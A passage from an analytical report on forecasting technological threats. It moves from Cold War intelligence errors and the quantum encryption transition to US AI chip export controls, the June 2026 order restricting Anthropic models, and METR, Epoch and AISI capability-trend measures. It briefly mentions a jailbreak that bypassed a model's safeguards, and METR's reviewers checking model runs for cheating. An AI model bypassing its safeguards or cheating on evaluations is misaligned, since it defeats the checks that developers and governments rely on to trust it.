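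The effects of the error itself are hard to determine. Burr writes that the end of the American monopoly helped prompt NSC 68, a 1950 report calling for massive military spending, and made Stalin more willing to back North Korea's invasion of the South. Most of this probably followed from the bomb and would have happened even if the CIA had predicted the right month, but the government lost time to prepare. Some officials then overestimated Soviet capability. Within weeks, Air Force intelligence said the Soviet Union could drop atomic bombs on the north-western United States, although the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable weapons even at the end of 1951.

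The United States detected the first Soviet test despite the bad forecast. Officials such as Lewis Strauss, who feared an "atomic Pearl Harbor", had pressed for a way to detect foreign tests, and the armed forces began organising one in 1947. Aircraft with special filters were flying routinely by the spring of 1949, and on 3 September one of them picked up radioactive debris between Japan and Alaska. The system's 111 earlier alerts had all had natural causes. If officials had planned around the most probable date, they could have put off the flights until 1953, and Stalin might have kept the test secret.

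### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik that October. The technology worked, and the Soviets had it first, but American analysts still had to forecast how many missiles they would build. In August 1958, the analysts judged that Soviet industry could field 100 ICBMs during 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962.

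*Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, a secret memorandum from May 1961, lists the widely different forecasts that the agencies had made the year before.

| Forecast of Soviet ICBMs on launchers | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |

The Air Force, which operated America's long-range bombers and ICBMs, gave the highest numbers, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. The evidence was weak enough for each service to believe what suited it, so the pattern doesn't prove bad faith.

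In September 1961, the intelligence agencies made what they called a "sharp downward revision". Their new estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, since published by the State Department, put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. By that count, even the Army and Navy had overestimated the force by a factor of at least two, and the Air Force by a factor of at least eight. A later estimate in the State Department archive reported that the Soviet Union had deployed its large first-generation missile on only four launchers, all at one complex.

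Satellite photographs did much to settle the matter, but contrary evidence had existed for some time. In April 1960, a group of military and intelligence analysts reported that they could find only one operational Soviet ICBM site. The official estimate did not reflect this finding for another 17 months.

In 1949, analysts had expected the Soviet bomb later than it came because they reasoned from a supposed shortage. After 1957, they expected too many missiles because they assumed the Soviet Union would build as many as its industry could, when it was in fact waiting for better designs. The later estimate put the force at 205 to 235 operational launchers in mid-1964, so it reached the size the Air Force had forecast for 1961 about three years late.

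The United States had built far more missiles than the Soviet Union. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and the country went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. How much the forecasts contributed to that build-up is disputed. In a 1968 talking paper in its *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, the CIA conceded that the estimates contributed to the crisis but denied that they caused it. The CIA had a reputation to protect, but Sputnik and an election would probably have caused alarm even without its estimates. Soviet leaders knew how few missiles they had, so an American build-up meant to close the gap would have looked to them like a bid for superiority.

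### Japan's Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

In 1981, Japan announced a ten-year programme to build a "fifth generation" of computers that could reason and communicate more like people. Although Japan was an American ally, Americans feared that the United States would lose an industry on which its armed forces depended. An American paper from the 1980s, which the Nautilus Institute (2012) made public, reported almost unanimous agreement that national security required the country to stay dominant in advanced computing. According to an overview by EPFL, a Swiss university, American officials saw the Japanese project as a challenge like Sputnik, and Britain started its own programme, Alvey.

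The American answer came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm. In *Strategic Computing* (1983), DARPA promised a new generation of "machine intelligence technology". The programme lasted ten years and cost about $1 billion. *Computer technology*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history of the programme, lists the three products meant to win over the armed forces: an automated assistant for Air Force pilots, battle-management software for the Navy and robotic vehicles for the Army.

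DARPA's experts disagreed about making such promises. Robert Kahn, who led its computing research, thought the technology's course was too uncertain to name applications in advance. According to the Good Science Project, DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, also knew the work was uncertain but understood that getting a larger budget would require specific promises. The forecast that Washington heard was therefore partly meant to win funding.

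Neither country built the thinking machines it wanted. The Los Angeles Times (October 1989) reported that the Japanese project had veered away from advancing AI, though American computer scientists who saw its hardware were impressed and thought it had met its main goal of extending computer technology. Both forecasts failed in this case. The second failed because the first did, since Japan could not be close to a technology that nobody yet knew how to build.

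This error also cost the least. A hundred million dollars a year was less than a tenth of one percent of the American defence budget, and some of the money paid for research on chips and computer design that did not depend on machine intelligence.

The case appeals to sceptics because it was about AI, and it shows that a defence agency can badly misjudge when machine intelligence will arrive. But it is weak evidence that such forecasts always fail. Machines that converse and write programs arrived about forty years later, mostly through neural networks trained on huge amounts of data rather than the hand-written rules and logic popular in the 1980s. DARPA's planners also proposed to create abilities that no computer had, whereas forecasters today can extend a measured trend in working systems.

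### Encryption and the quantum computer

Much of the world's encryption relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a useful amount of time. In 1994, Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster, could solve some of these problems. Nobody has built one large enough. *Quantum Computing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, confirms that today's machines cannot break the encryption that federal agencies use. Some experts expect a quantum computer that can break it within 10 to 20 years, but forecasts vary widely.

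Governments have set deadlines anyway. *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), an executive order of 22 June, requires agencies to protect their most important systems with post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Agencies must change how those systems agree on secret keys by the end of 2030 and change their digital signatures by the end of 2031. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the earlier federal deadline was 2035. New purchases for national security systems must also use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027.

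The main reason not to wait is that an adversary can copy encrypted data now, store it, and read it once a code-breaking computer exists. Suppose that data must stay secret for s years, that replacing the encryption takes m years, and that the computer is T years away. Some secrets will leak if s + m is greater than T. With s = 20 and m = 5, the replacement is already late for any computer that arrives within 25 years. This is the lead-time rule with the life of the secret added. Replacement is much less urgent for a message that matters for only a week, because s is almost zero. It is also less urgent for signatures, because an adversary can't forge them until the computer works, which probably explains their later deadline.

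Because encrypted data can be stored, the exact date when a rival could read it also matters less. A secret copied today may still matter in both 2035 and 2040, so the United States doesn't need to know in which of those years China will have a quantum computer that can break the encryption. Neither forecast has yet come true or failed. If no such computer is ever built, governments will have spent money and effort on a threat that did not exist, though they will have a better record of which encryption they use and where.

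Setting a deadline early does not guarantee that agencies will act promptly. A restricted GAO report from September 2025, before the executive order, found that none of the 24 agencies it examined had fully carried out the preparatory steps. In the R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026), Mark Dalton welcomes the National Security Agency's 2 December call for a faster transition but finds its urgency slightly alarmist, since the steps it lists will take months or years. He warns that rushing them would cause outages. By September, only 16 post-quantum products had the certification that federal buyers require.

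The transition also depends on a third forecast, that the new encryption will hold. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the new American standards. Unreleased Claude models helped find it, according to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026). For the problems it covers, with other features of the system held fixed, the attack takes about n^(log n) steps, where n measures the size of the problem. The number of steps grows much more slowly with n than experts had believed necessary.

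The attack poses no practical danger yet. The Cryptography Incident Review Group calculates in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that breaking even the weakest versions of the standards this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, vastly more than earlier attacks need. The group expects the attack to improve, but advises governments to continue the transition because a much smaller quantum computer could break the encryption now in use. It also wants systems in which any one method can be replaced quickly. That flexibility is useful even if the forecast is wrong, as the detection flights of 1949 were.

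### Limits of the comparison

Germany, the Soviet missile force and Japan were all further behind than Americans feared, and the Soviet bomb programme was further ahead than they thought. The forecast about the rival was therefore wrong in all four cases whose outcome is known, while the forecast about the technology was wrong only in the Japanese case. Four cases picked with hindsight cannot establish how often either kind of forecast fails, so they are not enough reason for governments to trust their engineers over their spies. These cases are famous partly because somebody was badly wrong, and accurate estimates of a rival's programme seldom become famous. A fair sample would also include technologies that officials rightly ignored and others that arrived before anyone had thought to prepare.

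The earlier technologies also differ from AI in who built them. Governments ran the Manhattan Project and the Soviet missile programme, kept them secret and decided how large they should be. Frontier AI models are built by companies that sell access to them, so a rival can learn a good deal about an American model by becoming a customer. Those companies, like Cooper, also have a commercial interest in the technology.

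AI is also easier to copy than the atomic bomb was. Spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two, but it still had to find uranium ore and build reactors. A company can use the answers of a leading AI model to train its own, a method called distillation. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency warned that Chinese firms were doing this to American models on an industrial scale. Copying still takes chips and skilled engineers, but assuming that a rival must repeat every step of the American work would be the same mistake the CIA made in 1948.

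Physical evidence corrected the errors of 1949 and 1961. A nuclear test leaves debris in the air, and a satellite can photograph a missile launcher. As Kreps pointed out, nobody can count AI progress that way, so an error about a rival's progress could last much longer.

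## Government decisions: chip controls and official warnings

A government cannot see a rival's AI progress in satellite photographs, but it can try to control who buys the chips that AI needs. Since 2022, the United States has tried to slow China's AI development mainly by restricting those chips. Its regulations and speeches are good evidence of what officials were willing to say they feared, but weak evidence that the fears were correct, because a government can act just as readily on a bad forecast.

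### As large a lead as possible

For years, American export policy let China buy better technology provided the United States stayed a couple of generations ahead. On 16 September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said this was no longer enough. According to the White House transcript, he said the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic chips, which do a computer's calculations, and memory chips, which store its data.

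Suppose that each generation of chips takes two years and doubles performance. A country that stays two generations ahead always has chips four times as good as its rival's. If it instead holds the rival to today's best chip, its advantage grows from nothing at first to twofold after two years, eightfold after six and 32-fold after ten. A fixed limit therefore has most of its effect in later years, whatever reasons officials give for it. It works only if chips keep improving and the rival cannot make its own.

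Sullivan expected computing technologies, including AI, to matter most over the coming decade, along with biotechnology and clean energy. He did not mention AGI or any AI weapon, but he said advances in computing were already driving military modernisation. He also thought the technology restrictions on Russia earlier that year had shown that export controls could wear down an adversary's forces over time. He said Russia had resorted to using chips from dishwashers in its military equipment.

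### The controls of October 2022

Three weeks later, on 7 October, the Commerce Department announced the new controls. In *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing*, the law firm Covington (2022) described them as an approach to "technology containment" that Sullivan's speech had previewed.

*Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, by the Washington think tank CSIS (2022), divided the policy into four parts. One required a licence to sell China any chip that could both perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Developers train large AI models on many linked chips, whereas the chips in games consoles work alone, so the second condition exempted console chips. Officials told sellers to expect refusal, which made the requirement a ban in practice.

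By itself, a ban on sales would have handed Chinese chip designers a protected market. The other three parts closed off that escape:

- Factories anywhere in the world that relied on American tools could no longer make high-end AI chips for Chinese designers.
- American firms could no longer sell China the equipment to make advanced chips itself.
- They also could not sell it the components to build such equipment.

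The limits on equipment, which the Bureau of Industry and Security summarised in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), applied to making logic chips of the 16- and 14-nanometre generations or more advanced. SMIC, China's most advanced logic chipmaker, had started mass production at 14 nanometres only in 2022, eight years after Intel. CSIS pointed out that the United States was now trying to push Chinese technology below the level it had already reached.

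The controls applied to all of China because narrower ones had failed. In 2015, the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres. Shell companies bought the chips, and the National University of Defense Technology used them to build leading supercomputers. China also has a policy of "military-civil fusion", which gives its armed forces access to the best commercial technology.

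The rule itself, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022), lists the military uses that concerned the Bureau, including designing and testing nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, making faster and more accurate military decisions, planning logistics, gathering signals intelligence, and jamming. The Bureau also objected to AI surveillance of Chinese citizens. It wrote that China was already using advanced computing for nearly all of these purposes, and that the rule responded to China's "demonstrated intent and ability". It addressed future AI mainly by citing China's announced aim of leading the world in the field by 2030.

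Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, gives a different account of the chip controls, which Brookings quotes in *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026). Miller thinks "the real cause" was the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI, which he traces to scaling laws. If he is right, officials acted on the trend before most people had seen a convincing chatbot, since OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the end of November 2022.

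Both accounts can be true. An agency that must defend a regulation to exporters and Congress has good reason to cite what a rival is already doing, even if its staff worry more about what comes next. The thresholds do not show which concern motivated the regulation, because supercomputers that simulate nuclear explosions and AI data centres both need fast links between their chips.

The Bureau also had to act quickly, because a restriction whose benefits build over ten years gives the other side a strong reason to stock up in the first few months. It put the rules into force within two weeks and took public comments afterwards. When companies complained, it replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and parts. Chinese firms had already been stockpiling, and CSIS reported that they were buying chipmaking equipment far faster than expected demand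 could explain.

### Frontier models enter the rules

A year later, the Bureau had learned that chips outside the controls could train AI models almost as well as the banned ones. On 17 October 2023, it dropped the condition about exchanging data and adopted a measure, total processing performance, that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each number it handles. A chip that does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, which became the main threshold. Chips that scored as little as 1,600 also fell under the strictest controls if they packed enough performance into a small area, since a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips to match a large one. The new rules also covered Chinese companies' operations abroad, because some had been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries.

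The stated reasons changed too. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo still spoke of a "clear focus on military applications" in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). But in the rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau now expressed concern about chips that could train "frontier AI models". It thought these models had the greatest "potential" for advanced warfare applications, such as unmanned combat systems, automatic target recognition, cyberattacks and guidance for hypersonic weapons.

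Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary for export administration, was more explicit at a briefing that November. In WTTL's *Thea Kendler Discusses the Oct 17th Rules*, she described efforts to keep China from "dangerous absolute capabilities that could emerge from future AI models". She also wanted to preserve a relative American advantage. Her reference to future models is the clearest official statement that the chip controls were about the trajectory of AI capability. Kendler insisted that the policy's intent had not changed since 2022, which fits Miller's account, though officials often describe a broader rule as a continuation of the old one.

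On 13 January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued its most far-reaching controls, the "diffusion rule". *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access*, by the law firm Gibson Dunn (2025), describes the rule as aimed at both frontier models and the computing power to create them. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025), the rule would have required licences to export certain advanced chips anywhere in the world. It would also have placed the first export controls on model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) offered exceptions for buyers in countries that raised no security concerns.

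The diffusion rule required licenses for chip sales worldwide. A government would have little reason to do this if it worried only about the weapons China is building now, but more reason if it thought a large enough cluster of chips anywhere might produce a model that changes the balance of power. Brookings attributes both the diffusion rule and the 2023 update to the chip export controls to this kind of thinking. If superintelligence was only a few years away and needed chips that only the United States had, delaying rivals by a few years might have given American companies a permanent lead.

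On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with other countries, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). But the department strengthened other chip controls on the same day, and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge, promised to keep the technology away from adversaries. The two administrations disagreed about how much to restrict other countries in order to restrict China.

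### Whether compute measures danger

Critics object that computing power is a poor proxy for military danger. A limit on the world's best chips does not keep dishwasher chips, Sullivan's own example, out of a missile. A small model trained for one task, such as recognising vehicles in drone footage, may be more useful to an army than a huge general one. The same data centre can train a targeting system or a shopping assistant, so a limit on chips also restricts a great deal of harmless work.

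Better algorithms and distillation make compute an imperfect guide even to a model's general ability. Kendler acknowledged another gap, which is that the controls limit individual chips, but a buyer can reach the same capability by networking many weaker ones. She therefore asked industry for technical ways to cap the size of such networks.

These criticisms weaken the reasons given in the 2022 rule more than the ones Miller reports. A country's stock of advanced chips is a poor measure of what its army can do this year, but a better measure of how fast its companies can improve general-purpose models. A chip threshold is therefore a reasonable way to slow a rival's overall progress. But because scaling laws do not predict particular abilities, a government that sets a threshold cannot know which dangerous abilities it has delayed, or by how long.

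### The H200 decision and eight possible worlds

In December 2025, President Trump announced that the government would approve licences to sell China the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip that is much slower than the company's newer B300. Sullivan told the New York Times that the decision was "nuts" and that the United States was giving away its advantage.

Brookings describes the terms for chip exports to China as of 26 February 2026. American officials would consider licences case by case instead of refusing them by default. Exports could not exceed half the volume sold to American customers, and sellers had to check that their buyers were not military. The American government would collect 25 percent of the price. No chips had shipped yet, because American security reviews were unfinished and China had not completed its own import rules. Washington was still using the licensing system that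 Biden's officials built in 2022, but now to manage sales it had previously blocked.

Whether the sales were a mistake depends on what one expects of AI. Sullivan and Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the government, made this point in a January 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, which Kritik Bakış reprinted as *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They argue that confident policy advice rests on unstated answers to three questions: whether AI progress will accelerate towards superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether rivals will find breakthroughs easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier or plans to imitate what others build. Each question has two answers, which makes eight possible worlds.

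| World | Superintelligence within reach? | Copying | China racing? | What the United States might do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Yes | Consider a new Manhattan Project and tighten export controls as far as it can enforce them |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | No | Protect its lead, slow down for safety and share access selectively with allies |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Yes | Keep up at the frontier while building cyber and biological defences |
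| 4 | Yes | Easy | No | Hold back, or use a brief lead to strengthen defences |
| 5 | No | Hard | Yes | Fund long-term research, keep export controls and spread AI through industry and the armed forces |
| 6 | No | Hard | No | Use a comfortable lead to work on safety, medicine and education |
| 7 | No | Easy | Yes | Compete to spread American systems abroad, with less use for export controls |
| 8 | No | Easy | No | Compete for customers, much as countries did over 5G networks |

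World 1 is the one that justifies extreme measures, and it requires three forecasts to all come true. If the forecasts were independent, a planner who was 70 percent sure of each would give World 1 only about a one-in-three chance. But the forecasts affect each other. Sullivan and Feldman think China would start racing almost immediately if the United States reached superintelligence, and American export controls can make copying harder.

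The essay advises the government to choose the world it thinks most likely, test each policy against it, and then hedge against the worst of the others. It also recommends keeping a plan ready for every world and having intelligence agencies watch for signs that the odds have changed. The essay doesn't estimate those odds. It can help two officials identify which forecast they disagree about, but they would have to settle the disagreement by other means.

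The table also shows that the case for chip controls depends heavily on how hard copying is. In World 5, AI levels off short of superintelligence, yet Sullivan and Feldman still consider the controls valuable because copying is hard. In World 3, superintelligence is possible but copying is easy. They consider the controls essentially useless if copying is easy because China has good chips of its own, but the controls might still buy some time if the reason is that China can steal or imitate models.

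### The claim that progress had stalled

A February 2026 Brookings commentary focused on the first of these forecasts. It argued that scaling had "hit a wall", with only modest gains on selected tests and no dramatic breakthroughs, and that future progress would come from useful applications such as coding tools. If superintelligence was not close, it argued, strict controls would shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese suppliers. Critics of the September 2022 restrictions had made a similar point about lost sales.

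The claim that AI progress had hit a wall was soon out of date. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April, and that the model's hacking abilities alarmed the government enough to prompt an executive order in June. Anyone who supports looser controls now needs a reason other than stalled progress.

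Brookings made an argument about copying, though it gave it less weight. The Chinese company Zhipu had released GLM-5, an open-source model built entirely with Chinese chips, and Brookings judged it similar in coding ability to American models. If Chinese companies can keep doing this, export controls cost American firms sales and gain little in return, however fast the frontier moves. Brookings partly obscured this point by treating technology that leads to superintelligence as hard to imitate, whereas Sullivan and Feldman treat whether AI leads to superintelligence and whether it is hard to imitate as separate questions. How long the American lead lasts is therefore at least as useful for judging the controls as how fast the leaders are improving.

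### What Beijing wants

China's announced goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 leaves unclear whether its priority is to have the best models or to put good ones to work in more factories, offices and military units. In 2022, Sullivan described a competitor determined to overtake the United States and willing to spend almost without limit. By 2026, he and Feldman treated China's strategy as an open question and noted that different Chinese institutions might pursue different aims.

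China's response to the H200 offer suggests that it is not in an all-out race. According to Brookings, China approved some imports but limited them to keep up its drive for self-reliance. A government that expected superintelligence within a year or two would probably want every good chip it could get. But such a government might also fear depending on a supplier that could cut it off again, as the United States did in 2022, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

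China's government formally acknowledged the dangers of frontier AI in November 2023, when it joined the United States, Britain and other governments in signing the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

The declaration shows that concern about AI's trajectory extends beyond Washington. It does not reveal China's strategy, because a government that believed the warning might try either to slow AI development everywhere or to reach more capable systems first. It also does not show how strongly Chinese leaders hold these fears, since it was not binding. It does make it a little more plausible that the US and Chinese governments would see a common interest in keeping superintelligence under human control, as Sullivan and Feldman's first world assumes.

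### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June 2026, the heads of the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a joint warning to business leaders. In NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), they predict that frontier models will exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and add that the timeline "is not years, it is months."

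That sentence is about the future, but much of the statement is about the present. The agencies wrote that AI "is already here", that adversaries were already using it to move faster, and that it was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. A company that rejected their claim that the next models would make attacks much easier would still have reason to act on their claim that AI had already made them easier.

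The statement includes no measurements and names no model, so readers cannot check why the agencies chose a timescale of months. Its signatories see secret intelligence about real attacks, which gives their judgement some weight. They also run organisations whose job is to persuade companies to take security more seriously, and a short timescale helps them do that.

The agencies' advice depends little on the exact date. They told companies to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install security updates faster, replace unsupported equipment, limit who can log in and rehearse for a breach. They admitted that none of this was new. A company that follows the advice will be better protected against ordinary criminals even if AI progress stops, so even a weak forecast justifies the cost. Lead time is the harder problem, because industrial systems often have long update cycles. An operator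 that needs two years to replace its old control computers is already late if the agencies' forecast is right.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On Friday 12 June, ten days before that warning, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both models that Tuesday, according to Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (2026). To be sure of complying, the company shut off both models for every customer, including Americans, as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

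The order to Anthropic was broader than the chip controls in one respect, because it covered showing controlled technology to foreigners inside the United States. American law can treat this as an export, but the Bureau had exempted it from the 2022 licence requirement for advanced chips. The order also came from an administration that had rejected the first export controls on model weights 13 months earlier.

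The directive's legal basis is hard to examine. The government had not released the text by 15 June, when Just Security published *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The names of the two models come from Anthropic's statement, which said the directive cited "national security authorities". An American official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

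The publicly known reasons concern present capability. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI after US bans foreign access* (Geo News, 2026) quotes a company statement saying Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass, or "jailbreak", Fable 5's safeguards. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling such weaknesses and said this had damaged the government's trust. Anthropic and the official differed on how much the flaw and the company's response mattered, but neither explanation depends on what a later model might do.

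The government was still acting on a kind of forecast. A bypass lets people use abilities a model already has, but officials had to predict who would use them and how much harm would follow. That forecast covered a much shorter period than the one behind the diffusion rule, and it proved easier to revisit. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions following a review, as Brittany Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

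Other companies took notice, and on 26 June OpenAI announced that it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. It received approval for a broad release in early July. Trump's executive order of 2 June had expressly stated that it did not create mandatory licensing of new models, but the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank and frequent critic of the president, argues that the government now had a licensing system in practice. OpenAI's account of the delay supports much of that argument, though a request backed by an implied threat is still not a legal requirement.

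In early August, the administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models" but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress describes these as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available at the time. This standard rises as more advanced models are released, whereas a chip threshold of 4,800 stays fixed until officials change it. The definition covers a model because of how it compares with others, before anyone has established what it can do.

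## Trend measurements: how fast capability rises and how long a lead lasts

Writing a rule that covers any model as good as the current best, or forecasting how good next year's best will be, requires a scale for comparing models. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, has built the best-known one, and the research group Epoch AI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) have built others. Their charts supply most of the evidence for premise 2 of the argument, that capability is rising quickly.

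### METR's time horizon

METR rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays people to do the tasks, which mostly involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. These people average about five years' experience and generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long.

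The model then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. METR fits a curve to the results that gives the model's chance of success, p, on a task of any length t. In simplified form:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂h − log₂t)))

Here β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h, which METR calls the 50 percent time horizon, is the task length at which p equals one half. If h is 4 hours and β is 0.7, the model should succeed at about 80 percent of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 20 percent of sixteen-hour tasks.

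A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours, not to how long the model works alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success varies from one task to another. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

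The last step is to plot the horizons of successive leading models against their release dates, on a scale where each doubling takes up the same height. If the points lie near a straight line, the horizon is doubling at a steady rate. METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which multiplies it by about 3.3 each year.

The pace has since risen. AISI calculated in 2026 that METR's data implied a doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Claude Mythos Preview included, which is an eightfold increase per year. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the earlier chart showed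 a doubling every four months, and that the update, which adds much longer tasks, found some capabilities still growing exponentially.

### Epoch's index and AISI's cyber tasks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is based on test scores rather than human working time. Epoch AI combines the results of nearly 40 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, to estimate the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that took both tests. The index can therefore track progress over years in which old tests became too easy and new ones replaced them.

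Epoch AI calculates that the top score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A point has no everyday meaning, so the index is more useful for spotting a change of pace than for judging what a model can do. Epoch AI found that growth in the top score sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40 percent that October.

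AISI uses METR's approach to measure hacking ability. In its tasks, a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a target system, and AISI reports the task length at which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, this was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes how quickly its estimates of the trend went out of date. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months, and leaving out any one model kept it between 4.1 and 5.0. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether their results were the start of a new trend or a single jump.

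All three measures show capability growing quickly, and faster since 2024. They are not fully independent, because they test many of the same models and rely heavily on code and other work that a computer can grade. Their agreement is strong evidence that models are improving quickly at that kind of work.

### From a trend to a date

Suppose a model becomes dangerous once its time horizon reaches some threshold H*, and the best model's horizon today is H. If the horizon doubles every D months, the time left is:

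T = D × log₂(H* / H)

Going from a time horizon of 4 hours to one of 128 hours, about three working weeks, takes five doublings. That is 35 months at METR's 2025 estimate of seven months per doubling, but only 20 months at the 2026 estimate of four. A defence that takes 24 months to build would be ready 11 months early under the 2025 estimate and 4 months late under the 2026 one. A government using the earlier estimate would think it could wait most of a year before starting, while one using the later estimate would find it was already too late to finish in time.

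Even a large error in the threshold shifts the expected date of the danger only modestly. If 128 hours is too low by a factor of ten, the danger comes 3.3 doublings later, which is 13 months at the faster pace. Officials who disagree tenfold about how capable a model must be to threaten a power grid may therefore disagree by only about a year over when to be ready.

Today's horizon is also uncertain. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Under the formula, the two ends of that range give very different dates for reaching the same 128-hour threshold.

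| Horizon today | Doublings needed | Time left if D is 7 months | Time left if D is 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours (example above) | 5.0 | 35 months | 20 months |
| 5.3 hours (low end) | 4.6 | 32 months | 18 months |
| 12 hours (best estimate) | 3.4 | 24 months | 14 months |
| 66 hours (high end) | 1.0 | 7 months | 4 months |

In January 2026, the best measured time horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast 24 hours to allow for a possible speed-up. Opus 4.6 came out soon afterwards, and by early March Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative, while warning against taking the model's 12-hour figure literally.

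### When the tests run out

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because a test can't precisely measure a model that passes almost everything in it. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, and Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks that take eight hours or more. AISI can calculate a horizon only by capping how much text a model may process on each task, because success rates are too high without the cap. The cap keeps models comparable, but AISI acknowledges that the resulting horizons understate what they can do.

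The measurement is weakest for the models that security planners most need to know about, and it errs toward underestimating them. A model that passes every task has shown a minimum level of ability, but the results set no upper limit on that ability.

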